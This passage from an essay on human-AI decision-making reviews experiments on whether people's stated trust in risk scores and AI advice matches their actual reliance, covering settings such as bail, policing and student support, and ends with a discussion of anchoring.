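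Usefulness is closer to satisfaction than to trust. In a pilot study, one participant used the sliders only for the first few examples, to learn where the model's prediction would flip, and then stopped. Such a person can find the sliders helpful and still think the model is poor. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface design for high-stakes decisions, reports a similar split. Satisfaction rose after people used visual explanations, although the result is borderline (p = 0.050). The paper concludes that people may consider a system reliable without trusting it to guide their decisions. Confidence in a decision also differs from trust in the advice, since a person can feel confident precisely because she rejected the advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) recorded this kind of confidence by having lay people make parole decisions and rate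 how confident they were in them.

The finding that accuracy did not improve is fairly solid, because the groups were large and the same design detected a benefit in a third task, guessing a person's profession from a short biography. On biographies similar to its training data, the model was right 84% of the time and unaided people 64%, and people who saw its predictions became more accurate. In recidivism prediction the model's lead was much smaller, 68% against 61% in the Justice Department data, so people had less to gain from it.

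The evidence on over-reliance is less precise. Each participant judged ten defendants of the kind the model had learned from, and the model was wrong about roughly three of them. With 216 people per group, chance alone could produce a gap in over-reliance of about five percentage points between two groups, so a real effect of that size could have gone unnoticed.

Decisions can also change while accuracy stays about the same. People who saw the model's predictions during the test generally agreed with more of its wrong predictions than people who had no help, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. This can happen if the advice corrects about as many errors as it causes.

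Interactive explanations may have changed participants' predictions in ways that accuracy does not measure. Liu and colleagues asked participants which three facts had influenced their predictions most. In the COMPAS data, those who had used interactive explanations named race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often, than those who had not. In the Justice Department data, they named age and type of offence more often and previous convictions less often. These are self-reports, and participants may be mistaken about what influenced them. But two groups can each be right about 60% of the time and still misjudge different defendants.

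The researchers had trained the model only on people aged about 25 and over, and half of the test cases were younger. In the Justice Department data, the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 55% on the younger defendants, and participants agreed with it about ten percentage points less often. This drop does not by itself show that they trusted the model less, because the judgements of the group that never saw its predictions also matched them significantly less often. The paper calls agreement with wrong predictions "overtrust" in every group, including this one, so its "overtrust" figures include errors that people made without any advice.

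### Police officers choosing where to patrol

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, measured trust directly in an experiment on predictive policing, the use of past crime data to decide where to send patrols. They ran it separately with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people.

In each of eight rounds, participants read notes that supposedly came from a police officer's diary and from police intelligence, and chose a hotspot on a map. An AI assistant then recommended a hotspot, and they made a final choice. One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups also saw the reasons for it as text, visuals, or both. After every round, participants rated their trust in the assistant on a scale from −100 to +100.

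The assistant was simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which hotspot counted as correct, because nobody can know which patrol would have prevented the most crime. They made the assistant right in four of the eight rounds and the notes right in five, so a participant who always followed the notes would have done slightly better than one who always followed the assistant.

The officers' average trust was 61 in the group given the combined explanations and 41 across the other three groups. On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds, the same number they would have got right by always following the assistant. According to the paper, the combined explanations raised trust but did not lead to better decisions.

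"No better" could mean that the officers made the same choices as before, or that they followed both right and wrong recommendations more often and the gains and losses cancelled out. Mehrotra and colleagues recorded the switch rate and the agreement rate, which can distinguish these two possibilities, and report "no major differences" between the types of explanation. This suggests that decisions stayed the same, but the paper doesn't give the officers' rates.

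The evidence is also very weak because the study spread twelve officers over four groups. If each group had three officers, those given combined explanations made 24 decisions and the rest made 72. Even if those decisions were all independent, which they are not, a difference of 20 percentage points in the agreement rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The rise in trust is uncertain for the same reason. The paper calls it significant in the discussion but reports no significance test for the officers. The officers' attitudes also differed before the experiment began. One officer in the group without explanations had rated prior trust in predictive policing at 2 out of 10, compared with an average of 7.2, and wrote that using AI for this purpose was "fundamentally wrong". In a group of about three, one such officer can lower the average considerably.

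The second run was a better test, with 45 lay people in each group, and the rise in trust did not reappear. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.479) or on any of the four measures of decisions. Lay participants chose correctly in about three of the eight rounds, fewer than if they had always followed the assistant or always followed the notes.

The lay participants did rate the combined and visual explanations as more useful than no explanation. This resembles the recidivism result, but the effect was tiny. The analysis treated 1,440 ratings as separate observations although 180 people gave eight each, which exaggerates the evidence for a difference. The paper's test statistic also implies that the type of explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ratings, far less than the reported effect size of 0.2 suggests. The analysis of trust also treated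 repeated ratings as separate observations but still found no effect, which makes it more believable that the explanations had no sizeable effect on lay people's trust.

In this second run, lay people who agreed with the assistant more often also reported more trust in it. But several said they trusted it more when it picked the hotspot they had already chosen. For them, agreement seems to have produced the trust, so the correlation is weak evidence that trust would make anyone follow advice they disagreed with.

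### A weak correlation among 298 people

The two experiments above compared groups. Another approach is to test whether people who report more trust also rely more on the advice.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to act as staff in a university support office. Participants read the grades, family background and fee payments of 15 second-year students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, so that the office could offer help to those at risk. A simulated system advised them and was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%). Participants did not learn which answers were right until the end, when they also filled in an adapted version of the Human-Computer Trust scale.

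The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups in a two-by-two design. Half of the participants saw the advice at once, and half followed a two-step procedure. Within each half, some saw only the prediction, and the others also saw the three facts that best supported it. This let the researchers test the procedure and the explanation separately, and whether one changed the effect of the other.

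Stated trust correlated with the agreement rate at r = 0.25 (95% CI 0.14 to 0.35). In the two-step groups, where the researchers could measure switching, trust also correlated with the switch rate at r = 0.25 (95% CI 0.09 to 0.39). Trust and reliance were therefore probably linked, but only weakly.

A person with a trust score of 3.9 on the five-point scale would be expected to agree with the system about three percentage points more often than a person with the average score of 3.2, a difference of half a case in 15. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also agree with the system more often than average, compared with 50 if trust and agreement were unrelated. A probation service that used a trust questionnaire to find officers who rely too heavily on a risk score would pick the wrong people almost as often as the right ones.

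The link between trust and agreement may look weak partly because each participant judged only 15 students. Even if all participants had the same tendency to agree with the system, their agreement rates over 15 students would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points. Much of the difference between participants may therefore be noise, which no questionnaire could predict, and the link between trust and a person's lasting tendency to agree could be considerably stronger than 0.25. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because switch rates varied more than chance would produce, and trust predicted them no better than it predicted agreement rates.

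Agreement is also a poor measure of influence here. Participants agreed with 73% of the advice, but changed their answer in only 35% of the cases where they initially disagreed. These averages imply that about 60% of initial answers already matched the advice, so most of the agreement existed before participants saw the prediction.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire more often used the AI's explanation in reaching their decision (r = 0.26), a link similar in strength to the previous one. Those who used the underlying evidence more tended to have lower trust scores. Trust was somewhat more strongly linked to following the advice itself (the 0.43 mentioned earlier), but this still leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in people's behaviour unexplained.

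### Decisions that changed while trust stayed level

In the student experiment, the two-step procedure also had no overall effect on stated trust but raised over-reliance, the reverse of the pattern in the police study. The odds that a participant accepted a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high under the two-step procedure as when people saw the advice at once. If people who saw the advice at once accepted half of the wrong predictions, those using the two-step procedure would accept about 61%.

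This result was unwelcome because designers often recommend that people make their own judgement first to protect against over-reliance. It rests on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for every participant, and predictions about four other students might have produced a different result. The students' outcomes also had no consequences for the participants. Still, the difference was clear (p = 0.001), and a researcher who had looked only at the questionnaires would have concluded that the two procedures were interchangeable.

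The effect of explanations on trust differed significantly between the two procedures. Under the two-step procedure, average trust was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without them. When people saw the advice at once, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without them. Spillner and colleagues conclude that explanations raise trust under the two-step procedure and lower it under the other, but with groups of 72 to 78 people, each difference is too small to be reliable evidence on its own. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance.

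If the small rise in trust under the two-step procedure is real, it is another case in which trust rose without a detectable change in decisions. But the same explanations apparently lowered trust when people saw the advice from the start, so an office that used the explanations without the procedure might find lower trust on its questionnaires.

Participants who thought they knew little about university studies reported less trust in the system, but the experiment found no corresponding difference in how much they relied on it. People who feel they know little about a subject may doubt the advice and still follow it because they have nothing better to go on.

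### Trust and reliance rising together

Other experiments found a closer connection between trust and reliance. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated the jail time for each of 20 criminal cases before and after seeing a simulated AI's estimate. Some received accurate advice and others inaccurate advice, with explanations that sounded either human or abstract. Participants who received accurate advice reported more trust and relied on the advice more. Human-sounding explanations increased reliance only when the advice was accurate. A replication gave comparable results.

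Across the 20 repeated cases, a participant's earlier trust helped to predict her later reliance, and her earlier reliance helped to predict her later trust. Trust and reliance may therefore influence each other.

With accurate advice, trust rose over the sequence and reliance did not decline. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), an earlier paper on the same jail-time task, reports the same combination. Reliance could have risen or stayed level, so these results do not establish that trust rose while decisions stayed the same. Both trust and reliance were higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, which suggests that they change together.

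That comparison does not prove that trust caused the extra reliance, because accurate estimates of jail time are also more plausible. A participant who thinks a burglary deserves about two years may accept a suggestion of 26 months and dismiss one of nine years, whatever she thinks of the system. To isolate trust, researchers would have to change people's opinion of the system while keeping the advice identical, for instance by giving different descriptions of its track record.

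The timing of the trust rating matters too. The preliminary study in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) related the trust people reported after one problem to what they did on the next, so the decision could not have produced the rating. The paper also cites earlier work in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance. Trust in the moment could affect decisions even if general propensity to trust does not, but no experiment in this section compares the two.

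### How often trust rises and decisions stay the same

The table sorts the main comparisons by what happened to people's attitudes and decisions. "No detectable change" means only that the researchers found no clear difference.

| Comparison | Attitude to the advice | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: interactive or static explanations, recidivism | Usefulness up, trust not measured by questionnaire | No detectable change in accuracy or over-reliance |
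| Mehrotra and colleagues: combined or other explanations, 12 officers | Trust up, no significance test | No major differences |
| Mehrotra and colleagues: type of explanation, 180 lay people | Trust showed no detectable change, usefulness slightly up | No detectable change |
| Spillner and colleagues: two-step procedure or immediate advice | No overall change in trust | Over-reliance up |
| Spillner and colleagues: explanation or none | Direction of change in trust depended on the procedure | No detectable change in over-reliance |
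| Kahr and colleagues: accurate or inaccurate advice, jail time | Trust up | Reliance up |

In the table, only the 12 officers showed higher trust with no visible change in decisions, and the same explanations did not raise trust among 180 lay people. The recidivism experiment gives much better evidence that an explanation can please people without improving their predictions, but it measured perceived usefulness rather than trust. Neither experiment used an equivalence test, so neither can rule out changes in decisions large enough to matter in court.

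The pattern is therefore plausible but poorly established. These studies cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs, because they used different tasks, questionnaires and comparisons, and were not chosen as a representative sample of situations in which people receive advice.

The weaker claim that stated trust is an unreliable guide to what people do with advice is better supported. In some experiments, trust rose without a visible change in decisions. In others, over-reliance changed without an overall change in trust, or trust and reliance rose together. If a prison service adds explanations to its risk scores, a staff survey may show whether staff like them, but the service has to examine decisions to find out whether more prisoners get leave or whether staff catch more of the instrument's mistakes.

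It is uncertain how far these findings apply to judges. None of these experiments tested serving judges or probation officers. In the three experiments on recidivism, patrols and students, the advice came from simulated systems or from a simple model built for the study. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that experiments make prediction tasks comparable by simplifying the information that real judges have. A judge who has heard the defence lawyer may have good grounds to reject a score that an online participant, given seven facts and a coloured table, has no reason to question. Judges also have to answer for their decisions, and a trust questionnaire does not measure how much that responsibility affects them.

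## Why decisions can stay the same when trust rises

A judge can come to trust a risk score more and still release and detain the same people. There are at least eight explanations, and how a court should respond depends on which ones apply. For example, the court need not change anything if its judges had formed sound views of their own, but it has a problem that a trust questionnaire would not reveal if they were already following every score. Several explanations can hold at once, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than bail.

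### A cut-off that extra trust does not reach

Suppose a judge combines her own estimate of a defendant's risk with the score:

belief = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × score

The weight w runs from 0, if the judge ignores the score, to 1, if she adopts it. It is the same quantity as the weight of advice, and in the model, more trust means a higher w. Her own estimate of the risk is 0.30, the score is 0.50, and she detains anyone whose risk she believes to be above 0.45. With w = 0.2, her belief is 0.34. If her trust grows until w = 0.6, her belief rises to 0.42, and she still releases the defendant. She would detain him only if w went above 0.75. If the score were 0.40, she would release him however much she trusted it, because even adopting the score completely would leave her belief below 0.45.

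The model predicts that her probability estimates will move while her decision stays the same, but also that some decisions will change once she has heard enough cases. Among defendants with a score of 0.50, raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 changes the decision for those whose risk she had estimated at between 0.375 and about 0.44. If her own estimates were spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.45, that would be about 18% of these defendants. A cut-off can easily explain one unchanged decision, but it can explain hundreds only if few of her estimates fall just below it.

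People may also apply a cut-off less consistently than the model assumes. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, with advice from a statistical model. Some participants earned $0.36 for correctly predicting a re-arrest and $0.18 for correctly predicting none. To earn the most, they should have predicted re-arrest whenever they thought the chance was above one in three. For others, the researchers reversed the amounts, which moved the best cut-off to two in three. The researchers found no evidence that the payments affected predictions. Perhaps participants had no firm cut-off, or 18 cents was too little to make them think about one.

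The cut-off researchers use to define reliance can hide a change in how much people use advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested ways to improve people's use of language models. It counted people as relying on advice only if their weight of advice, a measure of how far they moved toward the advice, passed a threshold, and it repeated the analysis at several thresholds. Highlighting uncertainty significantly reduced the acceptance of correct advice at high thresholds, where people had to move most of the way to the advice to count. A study with a single low threshold could miss such an effect.

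### Too few disagreements

Greater trust in the advice can change a judge's decision only if the judge first disagrees with it. Suppose judges switch to the advice in 40% of disagreements, and greater trust raises that to 60%. If their first judgements match the advice in 70 of 100 cases, six more decisions change. If they match in 95, only one more changes.

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) first asked 305 people to make predictions without help, to learn which cases people tend to get wrong. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant in the COMPAS data would commit a new crime within two years, whether a face in a photograph belonged to someone over 21, and whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. The researchers then built artificial decision aids that were equally accurate but made errors on different cases. One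 kind erred on the cases people find hard, another on the cases people find easy, and a third at random.

In the main experiment, 596 other people judged 50 cases each, before and after seeing an aid's prediction. They rated the aid that erred on hard cases as more useful, accurate and predictable than the aid that erred on easy ones. Their decisions followed a different pattern:

| | Aid errs on hard cases | Aid errs on easy cases |
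|---|---:|---:|
| First judgement differs from the advice | 26% | 57% |
| Switch rate in these disagreements | 43% | 26% |
| Switches as a share of all cases | 11% | 15% |

People were more likely to change their decision when the aid they rated higher disagreed with them, but it disagreed so rarely that it changed fewer decisions overall. Anyone who counted only changed decisions would conclude that participants trusted it less. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the task, so the use of photographs and speed dates as tasks does not explain it alone.

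If this explanation is right, trust should be more closely related to the switch rate than to the agreement rate, because the switch rate leaves out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. In the student support experiment, however, trust correlated equally weakly with both. Some tasks also produce plenty of disagreement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* excluded every case in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, and 87% of answers to law-school admission questions and 89% of numerical estimates remained. If trust has no effect in a task like that, the reason cannot be a shortage of disagreements.

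### Trust that comes from agreement

People may trust a system because it agrees with them, as several participants in the patrol experiment said they did. Raees and Papangelis note that people can highly trust a system that agrees with them without properly assessing its advice. Their trust then grows in cases where they have no decision to change. If this is right, a judge whose views match the first 20 scores will report more trust than a colleague who disagreed with those scores, but will be no more willing to change her decision when the next score contradicts it.

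The experiment with artificial aids partly supports this. After each of the first 25 cases, participants learned whether they and the aid had been right, yet they still guessed that the aid that erred on hard cases was about six percentage points more accurate than the equally accurate aid that erred on easy ones. But agreement can't be the whole reason. Participants' first judgements matched the aid that erred on hard cases 74% of the time and the aid with random errors 56% of the time, but they did not rate the two significantly differently for usefulness or accuracy. Ratings fell clearly only for the aid that failed on easy cases, so mistakes that look absurd may lower trust more than agreement raises it.

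To test the effect of agreement, Fogliato and colleagues used two statistical models that were about equally accurate but gave opposite predictions for some defendants. In the first phase of the experiment, they chose between the models' predictions so that the advice matched a participant's prediction in nine, five or one of ten hard cases. In the second phase, everyone received advice from the same model. Earlier agreement had little detectable effect on how often participants followed this advice. It also had little effect on their probability estimates, so the result cannot be explained by estimates that shifted without crossing a cut-off. Higher agreement made people more confident in their predictions, but only if they had not been told the outcomes.

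Telling participants about the outcomes had a larger effect. Among those with the least earlier agreement, it lowered the later agreement rate from 76% to 66%. The weak results for agreement are inconclusive because the researchers divided 493 people into 18 groups of about 27. They acknowledge that small effects and a limited sample may explain why they found so little.

Agreement between people's first judgements and a system's advice also can't account for every rise in trust. When researchers randomly assign who sees explanations and give everyone the same advice, first judgements should match the advice about equally often in each group, so agreement can't explain why the group with explanations reports more trust. It can still explain why people who trust a system agree with it more often, or why trust grows over a series of cases in which the system keeps confirming a person's view.

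### Reliance with no room to rise

If a judge already follows the score whenever it differs from her own judgment, more trust can't make her follow it more often. Her switch rate would be close to 100% before her trust rose, and she would accept wrong scores as readily as right ones.

Few experiments find reliance that high. Participants in the student support experiment switched in 35% of disagreements, and those with the artificial aids switched in 26% to 43%. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked with a conversational AI and decided again. Between 38% and 44% changed from approval to rejection, depending on how warm the AI's messages were and how closely they were tailored to the user's situation. The share hardly varied, even though reliance could still have risen, since more than half of the participants did not make the change.

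People also tend to rely more on better advice, which they could not do if they already followed all advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which participants relied more on a system after reading or seeing that it was more accurate. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, switch rates were about 18 percentage points higher for aids that were right 84% of the time than for aids that were only as accurate as an unaided majority of people, which was right 60% of the time in the recidivism task.

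A court's average switch rate can hide judges who already switch every time, though. If half of the judges always switch to the AI's recommendation when they disagree with it and half never do, the court's switch rate is 50%. An explanation that raised trust only among the judges who always switch would leave every decision unchanged. Researchers can check for this by calculating each judge's switch rate, provided each judge disagrees with the AI often enough.

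Saturation is more plausible when an AI writes the whole answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could request advice from a generative AI. When they did, 53% of the plans they submitted were more than 80% similar to the AI's text. Someone who submits a near copy has little room to rely on the AI more. This kind of copying is more relevant to a probation report that an officer drafts with a language model than to a bail hearing, because a risk score is only a number.

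### Explanations that reassure without being used

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. Someone may be sure she knows how a lock works until she has to describe its parts. Similarly, a probation officer who sees coloured bars beside a risk score may feel she understands the score and trust it more, even if she couldn't say why the instrument rated a particular man as high risk. Her decisions would stay the same because she learned nothing from the bars. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, cite psychologist Ruth Byrne's warning that this illusion makes self-reported trust and satisfaction a poor test of an explanation.

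Their own data, which appear to overlap with those of the student support experiment, suggest that people often barely read explanations. The 283 participants recorded a first choice, saw the system's prediction and chose again. Some received no explanation, and the others saw highlighted facts, a bar chart or a text. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer as proof of having read it, and 87% of the participants shown it did not follow it. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on their second choice.

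The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, in which the system agreed with everyone who saw the instruction, so participants had little reason to read on. When the system agreed with them, they generally took about half as long to make their second choice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a similar finding, that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can scrutinize its reasoning less.

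When the system contradicted participants, explanations did change their choices. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, though this estimate is imprecise (95% CI 2.0 to 21.7), and about 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting gave the same information but had no significant effect, so the format seems to have mattered more than the content. The text made participants without experience of AI follow the system more, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Those who read it switched in 77% of disagreements when the system was right and in 73% when it was wrong.

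An explanation can also change people's decisions without increasing their trust in the system. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), 607 people decided whether to invest with borrowers, knowing only ten of each borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Everyone saw an AI's predictions of who would repay, and about half also saw coloured bars that showed how each trait contributed. People who saw the bars overrode the prediction in 27.8% of cases, against 22.6% for the others, and gave more weight to the traits that the bars marked as most important. Both groups earned money for guessing the AI's accuracy well, and their average guesses, 70.6% with the bars and 71.8% without, did not differ significantly, which suggests that the bars did not change how much people trusted the AI.

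*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports a similar result for a method of choosing which examples to show beside a prediction. The method helped people spot the system's errors but did not significantly change their trust or satisfaction, so explanations can have effects other than reassurance.

The kind of trust an explanation raises may also matter. Of the kinds *Personalized to Persuade* measured, only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance, and that evidence was borderline (p = 0.040). An explanation that makes a system seem friendlier but not more competent could raise a total trust score without raising reliance.

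Reassurance could still do harm by discouraging people from checking the advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI advice, one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who trusted the system would have had less reason to check. Less checking changes a decision only if the advice is wrong and a check would have exposed the error, so the effect would be easy to miss in an experiment with three or four wrong predictions.

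### Effects that pull in opposite directions

An explanation might help people recognise wrong advice but also make them less inclined to look for it. If the two effects were equally large, over-reliance would stay the same even though the explanation had changed how people decide.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for such opposing effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a machine-learning model. The researchers altered some of the model's input data so that its advice was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car contributed to the prediction. After the task, all participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

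The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency related to accepting false advice, which they defined as switching from a correct first judgement to the AI's wrong answer. A positive coefficient means people who found the AI more transparent accepted more false advice.

| Path from perceived transparency to accepting false advice | Coefficient |
|---|---:|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
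| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues found that perceived transparency, taken alone, went with less acceptance of false advice. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views went with more acceptance of false advice. Together, these two indirect effects outweighed the direct one, so the effects did not cancel out, and people who found the AI transparent accepted more false advice overall. The total effect on accepting correct advice was also positive (0.174), which suggests that these people relied on the AI more in general.

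The evidence for these paths is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Seeing explanations was barely correlated with trust in the AI's competence (0.10) or with accepting false advice (0.11), and chance could easily produce correlations of that size among 200 people. Participants rated transparency, competence and responsibility in one questionnaire after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have justified this to themselves by rating it as clear and competent. The beneficial direct effect appears only when the analysis holds trust and responsibility constant, and it is only just significant (p = 0.045). Without those controls, transparency was positively correlated with accepting false advice.

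A better test would vary responsibility as well as explanations. Researchers could tell half the participants that they will have to justify each decision to a supervisor. If shifted responsibility normally offsets the benefit of explanations, then explanations should reduce over-reliance more clearly among participants who expect to justify their decisions.

### Blame, workload, policy and self-confidence

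Trust is only one reason to follow a score. Judge Brandt detained a defendant because she feared blame, and she would have done so however much she trusted the score. A judge with forty hearings before lunch may follow scores to save time. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. In all these cases, a rise in trust gives the person another reason for the same decision.

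Policy aims can make trust irrelevant in the opposite direction. A judge may fully accept that a defendant has a 50% chance of missing a court date and still release him because she thinks jail is too harsh a response to that risk. In the weighted-belief model, her cut-off is above the score, so no value of w changes the decision. Training that convinced her the score was accurate would change her belief about the defendant but not her view of what justifies detention.

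People's confidence in their own judgement also matters to how much they rely on advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants who were more confident in their own planning relied less on the AI's advice, and those who were more confident in the AI relied on it more. The study found no sign that either relationship depended on the other. An explanation that teaches an officer how risk factors work could therefore raise her confidence in both the score and her own judgement without changing how much she relies on the score.

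Experts may also rate an adviser on one basis and decide the case on another. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Attitudes worsened in this case instead of improving, but decisions still stayed the same. Perhaps the radiologists based their decisions on the scan and paid little attention to the source of the advice.

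These motives are plausible, but someone can name a motive that would explain almost any stable decision. A motive is a useful explanation only if it leads to a prediction, for instance that a judge will follow high scores more often than low ones because only a release can bring her public blame. The payments in the re-arrest experiment were one attempt to vary motives, and they had no detectable effect. But losing a few cents on a wrong prediction is far less serious than the public blame a judge could face if a man she released killed somebody.

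### Small samples and obliging participants

The rise in trust may not be real, or decisions may have changed without the study detecting it. In either case, the mismatch between trust and decisions would be an artefact of the research.

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, suspect the first problem in their own results. They had 45 people try a system, built on language models, that warns users about scams in text conversations. Average trust rose from 3.89 to 4.60 on a five-point scale after a single guided session. Self-confidence, belief that AI can help and the perceived need for such a system rose too, and nobody's rating fell on any of the four questions. The researchers call this uniformity suspicious. They think it fits three other causes better than a real effect:

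- Demand effects occur when participants work out what the researchers hope to find and supply it.
- Acquiescence is a general readiness to agree with statements.
- A ceiling effect occurs when ratings gather near the top of the scale, where they can't register differences.

The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how far trust ratings would have risen after a session with a useless system. If ratings rose only because participants wanted to please the researchers, there is no reason to expect their decisions to change.

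The second problem is that a change can be too small for the study to detect, which is especially likely when few people take part. Mehrotra and colleagues calculated that they needed about 179 lay people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size 0.25, meaning that the type of explanation accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. The study could easily miss a smaller effect. If three of the 12 retired officers saw the combined explanations, they would have to differ in both trust and decisions from the other nine by about two standard deviations for the same chance of detection on each measure.

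Inaccurate advice can also make an experiment underestimate how much recommendations affect decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from a field experiment with the Public Safety Assessment to simulate how judges would respond to recommendations of different accuracy. The recommendations in the data matched the observed outcomes in about 54% of cases, and in the simulations, low accuracy led to an underestimate. This result follows from the model's assumption that judges respond less to less accurate advice, so it is not independent evidence of how judges behave. But if the assumption is right, judges who ignore a poor instrument in an experiment may still respond to a better one.

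### Three readings of a stable decision

There are at least three possible explanations when decisions stay the same after trust rises. The judges may be deciding independently of the score, they may already follow it almost every time, or its influence may have changed too little for the study to detect. The agreement rate can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers can do so by measuring the switch rate before and after the rise in trust and reporting how precise it is.

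Suppose three courts each run a training course that raises judges' trust in a recidivism score. The judges record a first judgement in each case before they see the score, and each court compares equal numbers of cases from before and after the course.

| | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases in each period | 2,000 | 2,000 | 240 |
| First judgement differs from the score | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
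| Switches before the course | 0 | 900 | 8 |
| Switches after the course | 0 | 900 | 10 |
| Agreement rate before | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement rate after | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The judges in Court A agree with the score because they usually reach the same conclusion independently. They never gave way in 100 disagreements, though they may be rejecting good advice. The judges in Court B give way in nine disagreements out of ten, so more trust could change few of their decisions in these cases. Wrong scores are a concern in Court B because its judges usually follow the score over their own view.

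Court C has too few cases to show whether the course changed judges' reliance on the score. Its switch rate rose from 40% to 50%, but with 20 disagreements in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −21 to +41 percentage points. The course may have had no effect, or it may have doubled how often judges switched to follow the score.

Asking judges for probability estimates as well as decisions can reveal influence that decisions alone would miss. If the judges in Court A moved their estimates towards the score after the course but never crossed their cut-offs, the switch rate would understate the score's influence, and a slightly higher score could change their decisions.

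Many judges see the score together with the file, so they have no judgement from before they saw it to record. A court could instead withhold the score in some cases at random. If judges detained about the same share of comparable defendants with and without the score, and there were enough cases to rule out a meaningful difference, the court would have evidence that the score has little overall effect. It would also have to make this comparison separately for defendants with high scores and those with low scores, because the score could lead judges to detain more high-scoring defendants and fewer low-scoring ones without changing the total.

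## Over-reliance that the decision-maker does not notice

By withholding its risk score in randomly chosen cases, a court could learn how much the score affects its judges' decisions, but not whether the judges know about the effect.

"Unconscious over-reliance" can mean three things. A judge may not know that a wrong score influenced her. She may know that it did but underestimate how much. Or she may believe that she checked the score against the file when she did not. Evidence for one of these often does not support the other two.

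### What would show that people are unaware

To test the first claim, researchers could show half of the participants a high score for a defendant and the other half a low score for the same defendant, then ask everyone whether the score had affected their estimate. If the people who answer "no" are right about themselves, their estimates should be the same on average whichever score they saw. If those among them who saw the high score still give higher estimates, the score affected some people who think it didn't.

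The second claim is about an amount, so a yes-or-no question can't settle it. Suppose people who see no score put a defendant's risk at 30% on average, and people who see a score of 60% put it at 45%. The score raised the second group's average estimate by 15 points. Researchers could ask that group what risk they would have estimated without the score. If the average answer is 40%, they have noticed only five of the 15 points.

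To test the third claim, researchers need a record of what people did, such as which documents they opened and for how long, and people's own account of what they checked. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who missed a hidden instruction had clearly not read the explanation closely, but that does not show that they thought they had. Judge Dunn, for example, detained a man without opening his file and knows that she did not check.

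The two-step procedure is poorly suited to testing the first claim. Participants usually see their own first answer next to the advice, so someone who then changes "no" to "yes" is very unlikely to miss the change. Showing the score from the start leaves more room for unnoticed influence and is closer to what happens in many courts.

### Anchoring

The usual reason for suspecting unnoticed influence is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to end up close to a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, people spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The average guess was 25% among those who had spun 10 and 45% among those who had spun 65.

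Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), found the same tendency in experienced legal professionals. Their participants read about a criminal case, received a demand for a particular sentence and then chose a sentence. The demand influenced their choice when it came from an irrelevant source, when the researchers told them it was random, and even when they produced it themselves by throwing dice. In the dice experiment, about a shoplifter, participants whose rigged dice showed a low number gave about five months on average, compared with about eight for those whose dice showed a high number. Expertise and experience did not reduce the effect.

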